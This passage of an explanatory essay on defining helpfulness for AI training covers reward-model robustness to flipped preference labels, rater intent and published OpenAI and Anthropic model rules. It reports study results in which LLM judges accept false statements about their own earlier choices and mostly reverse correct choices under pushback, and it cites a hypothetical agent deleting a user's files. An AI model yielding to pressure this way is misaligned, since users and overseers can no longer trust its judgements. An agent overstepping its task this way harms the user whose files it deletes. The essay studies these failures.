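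Wu also flipped labels at random to test how unreliable votes affect reward models. Flipping about a sixth of the labels halved the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers for a small model, while it took about a third for a larger one. Some shrinkage is inevitable and doesn't harm the ranking. If 80% of raters prefer the friendly email, flipping a sixth of the votes leaves 70% in favour, so the best-fitting difference falls from 1.39 to 0.85 points and the friendly email still scores higher. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did much more damage than reversing the 30% with the clearest winners. This matters because people's preferences are probably least settled when two answers are close.

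LLM judges aren't reliably more stable. Wu tested 15 models with a message that calmly misstated which answer they had chosen, and nine almost always objected. But one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time when its earlier reply gave no reasons, up from 1.5%. When a message stated the choice correctly but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91.4% of the time.

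These results could give someone who favours a reasonable reading a reason to rely on a written standard instead of users' reactions, but people or models would still have to apply it. The annotator who scored the reactor prompts 100 and 0 had only one criterion to apply, harm.

The results are less of a problem for defining helpfulness by intent. The tenant planned her complaint before either draft existed, so her plan doesn't depend on which one she reads first. People can have unstable opinions about a greeting, or about answers to someone else's question, and still know what they need an email for. This argument is weaker for open-ended requests. Someone who asks for birthday party ideas may not know what she wants until she sees some, so a varied list would help her more than an attempt to work out what she meant.

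A supporter of considered judgement can agree that first reactions are unstable and argue that requesters therefore need facts and time. This argument works when facts can settle the question, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. On a matter of taste, a requester's considered judgement may depend on the circumstances as much as their first reaction did.

Ghafouri and colleagues would keep some unstable ratings. They think developers can defensibly train on an answer that someone prefers in 75% of contexts, treating it as a weak preference. They suggest excluding or giving less weight to non-attitudes, and using repeated or reworded items to find them. This needs care with requesters, because a tenant who likes a friendly email in March and rejects a similar one in November, after three unanswered phone calls, would look inconsistent even though she was right both times.

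### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should interpret requests, and neither wants purely literal compliance. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns that an agent could misunderstand "clean up my desktop" and delete the user's files, and it recommends clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the letter and spirit of those with higher authority. OpenAI also expects agents to fill in details missing from a request, while carefully controlling the effects of their actions.

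The order of authority puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, then instructions from the system, the developer of the application and the user, so a user's intent counts only within limits that others have set. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, who may take only actions the client has explicitly or implicitly accepted. OpenAI's summaries of its December 2025 and August 2026 revisions to the Model Spec mention clearer guidance on false premises in requests, but no change to these principles.

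In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider the person's deeper goals, the standards they would take for granted and their long-term well-being, without being paternalistic.

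Both companies therefore start from the requester's intent, as far as the model can infer it. OpenAI's rules put more emphasis on whose instructions take priority and what an agent may do without asking, while Anthropic's put more on the goals behind a request. Anthropic's concern for long-term well-being also comes closer to considered judgement. Either set of rules should save the student's thesis. Anthropic's rules give the model a more direct reason to add a caution to the coffee recipe, though it still wouldn't know about the man's heart condition.

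These rules describe how models should behave but don't specify who judges their answers in training. Coyne calls a mismatch between a developer's public account of its training and how the training works "misattribution". A company would risk this if it presented raters' guesses about intent as users' own judgements. In Coyne's terms, raters who apply a company's rules extend its designers' judgement, but these designers have decided that the requester's intent matters. A rater who chooses the friendly email for this tenant therefore fails the company's own standard, and the company can't discover the error from the tenant's one sentence.
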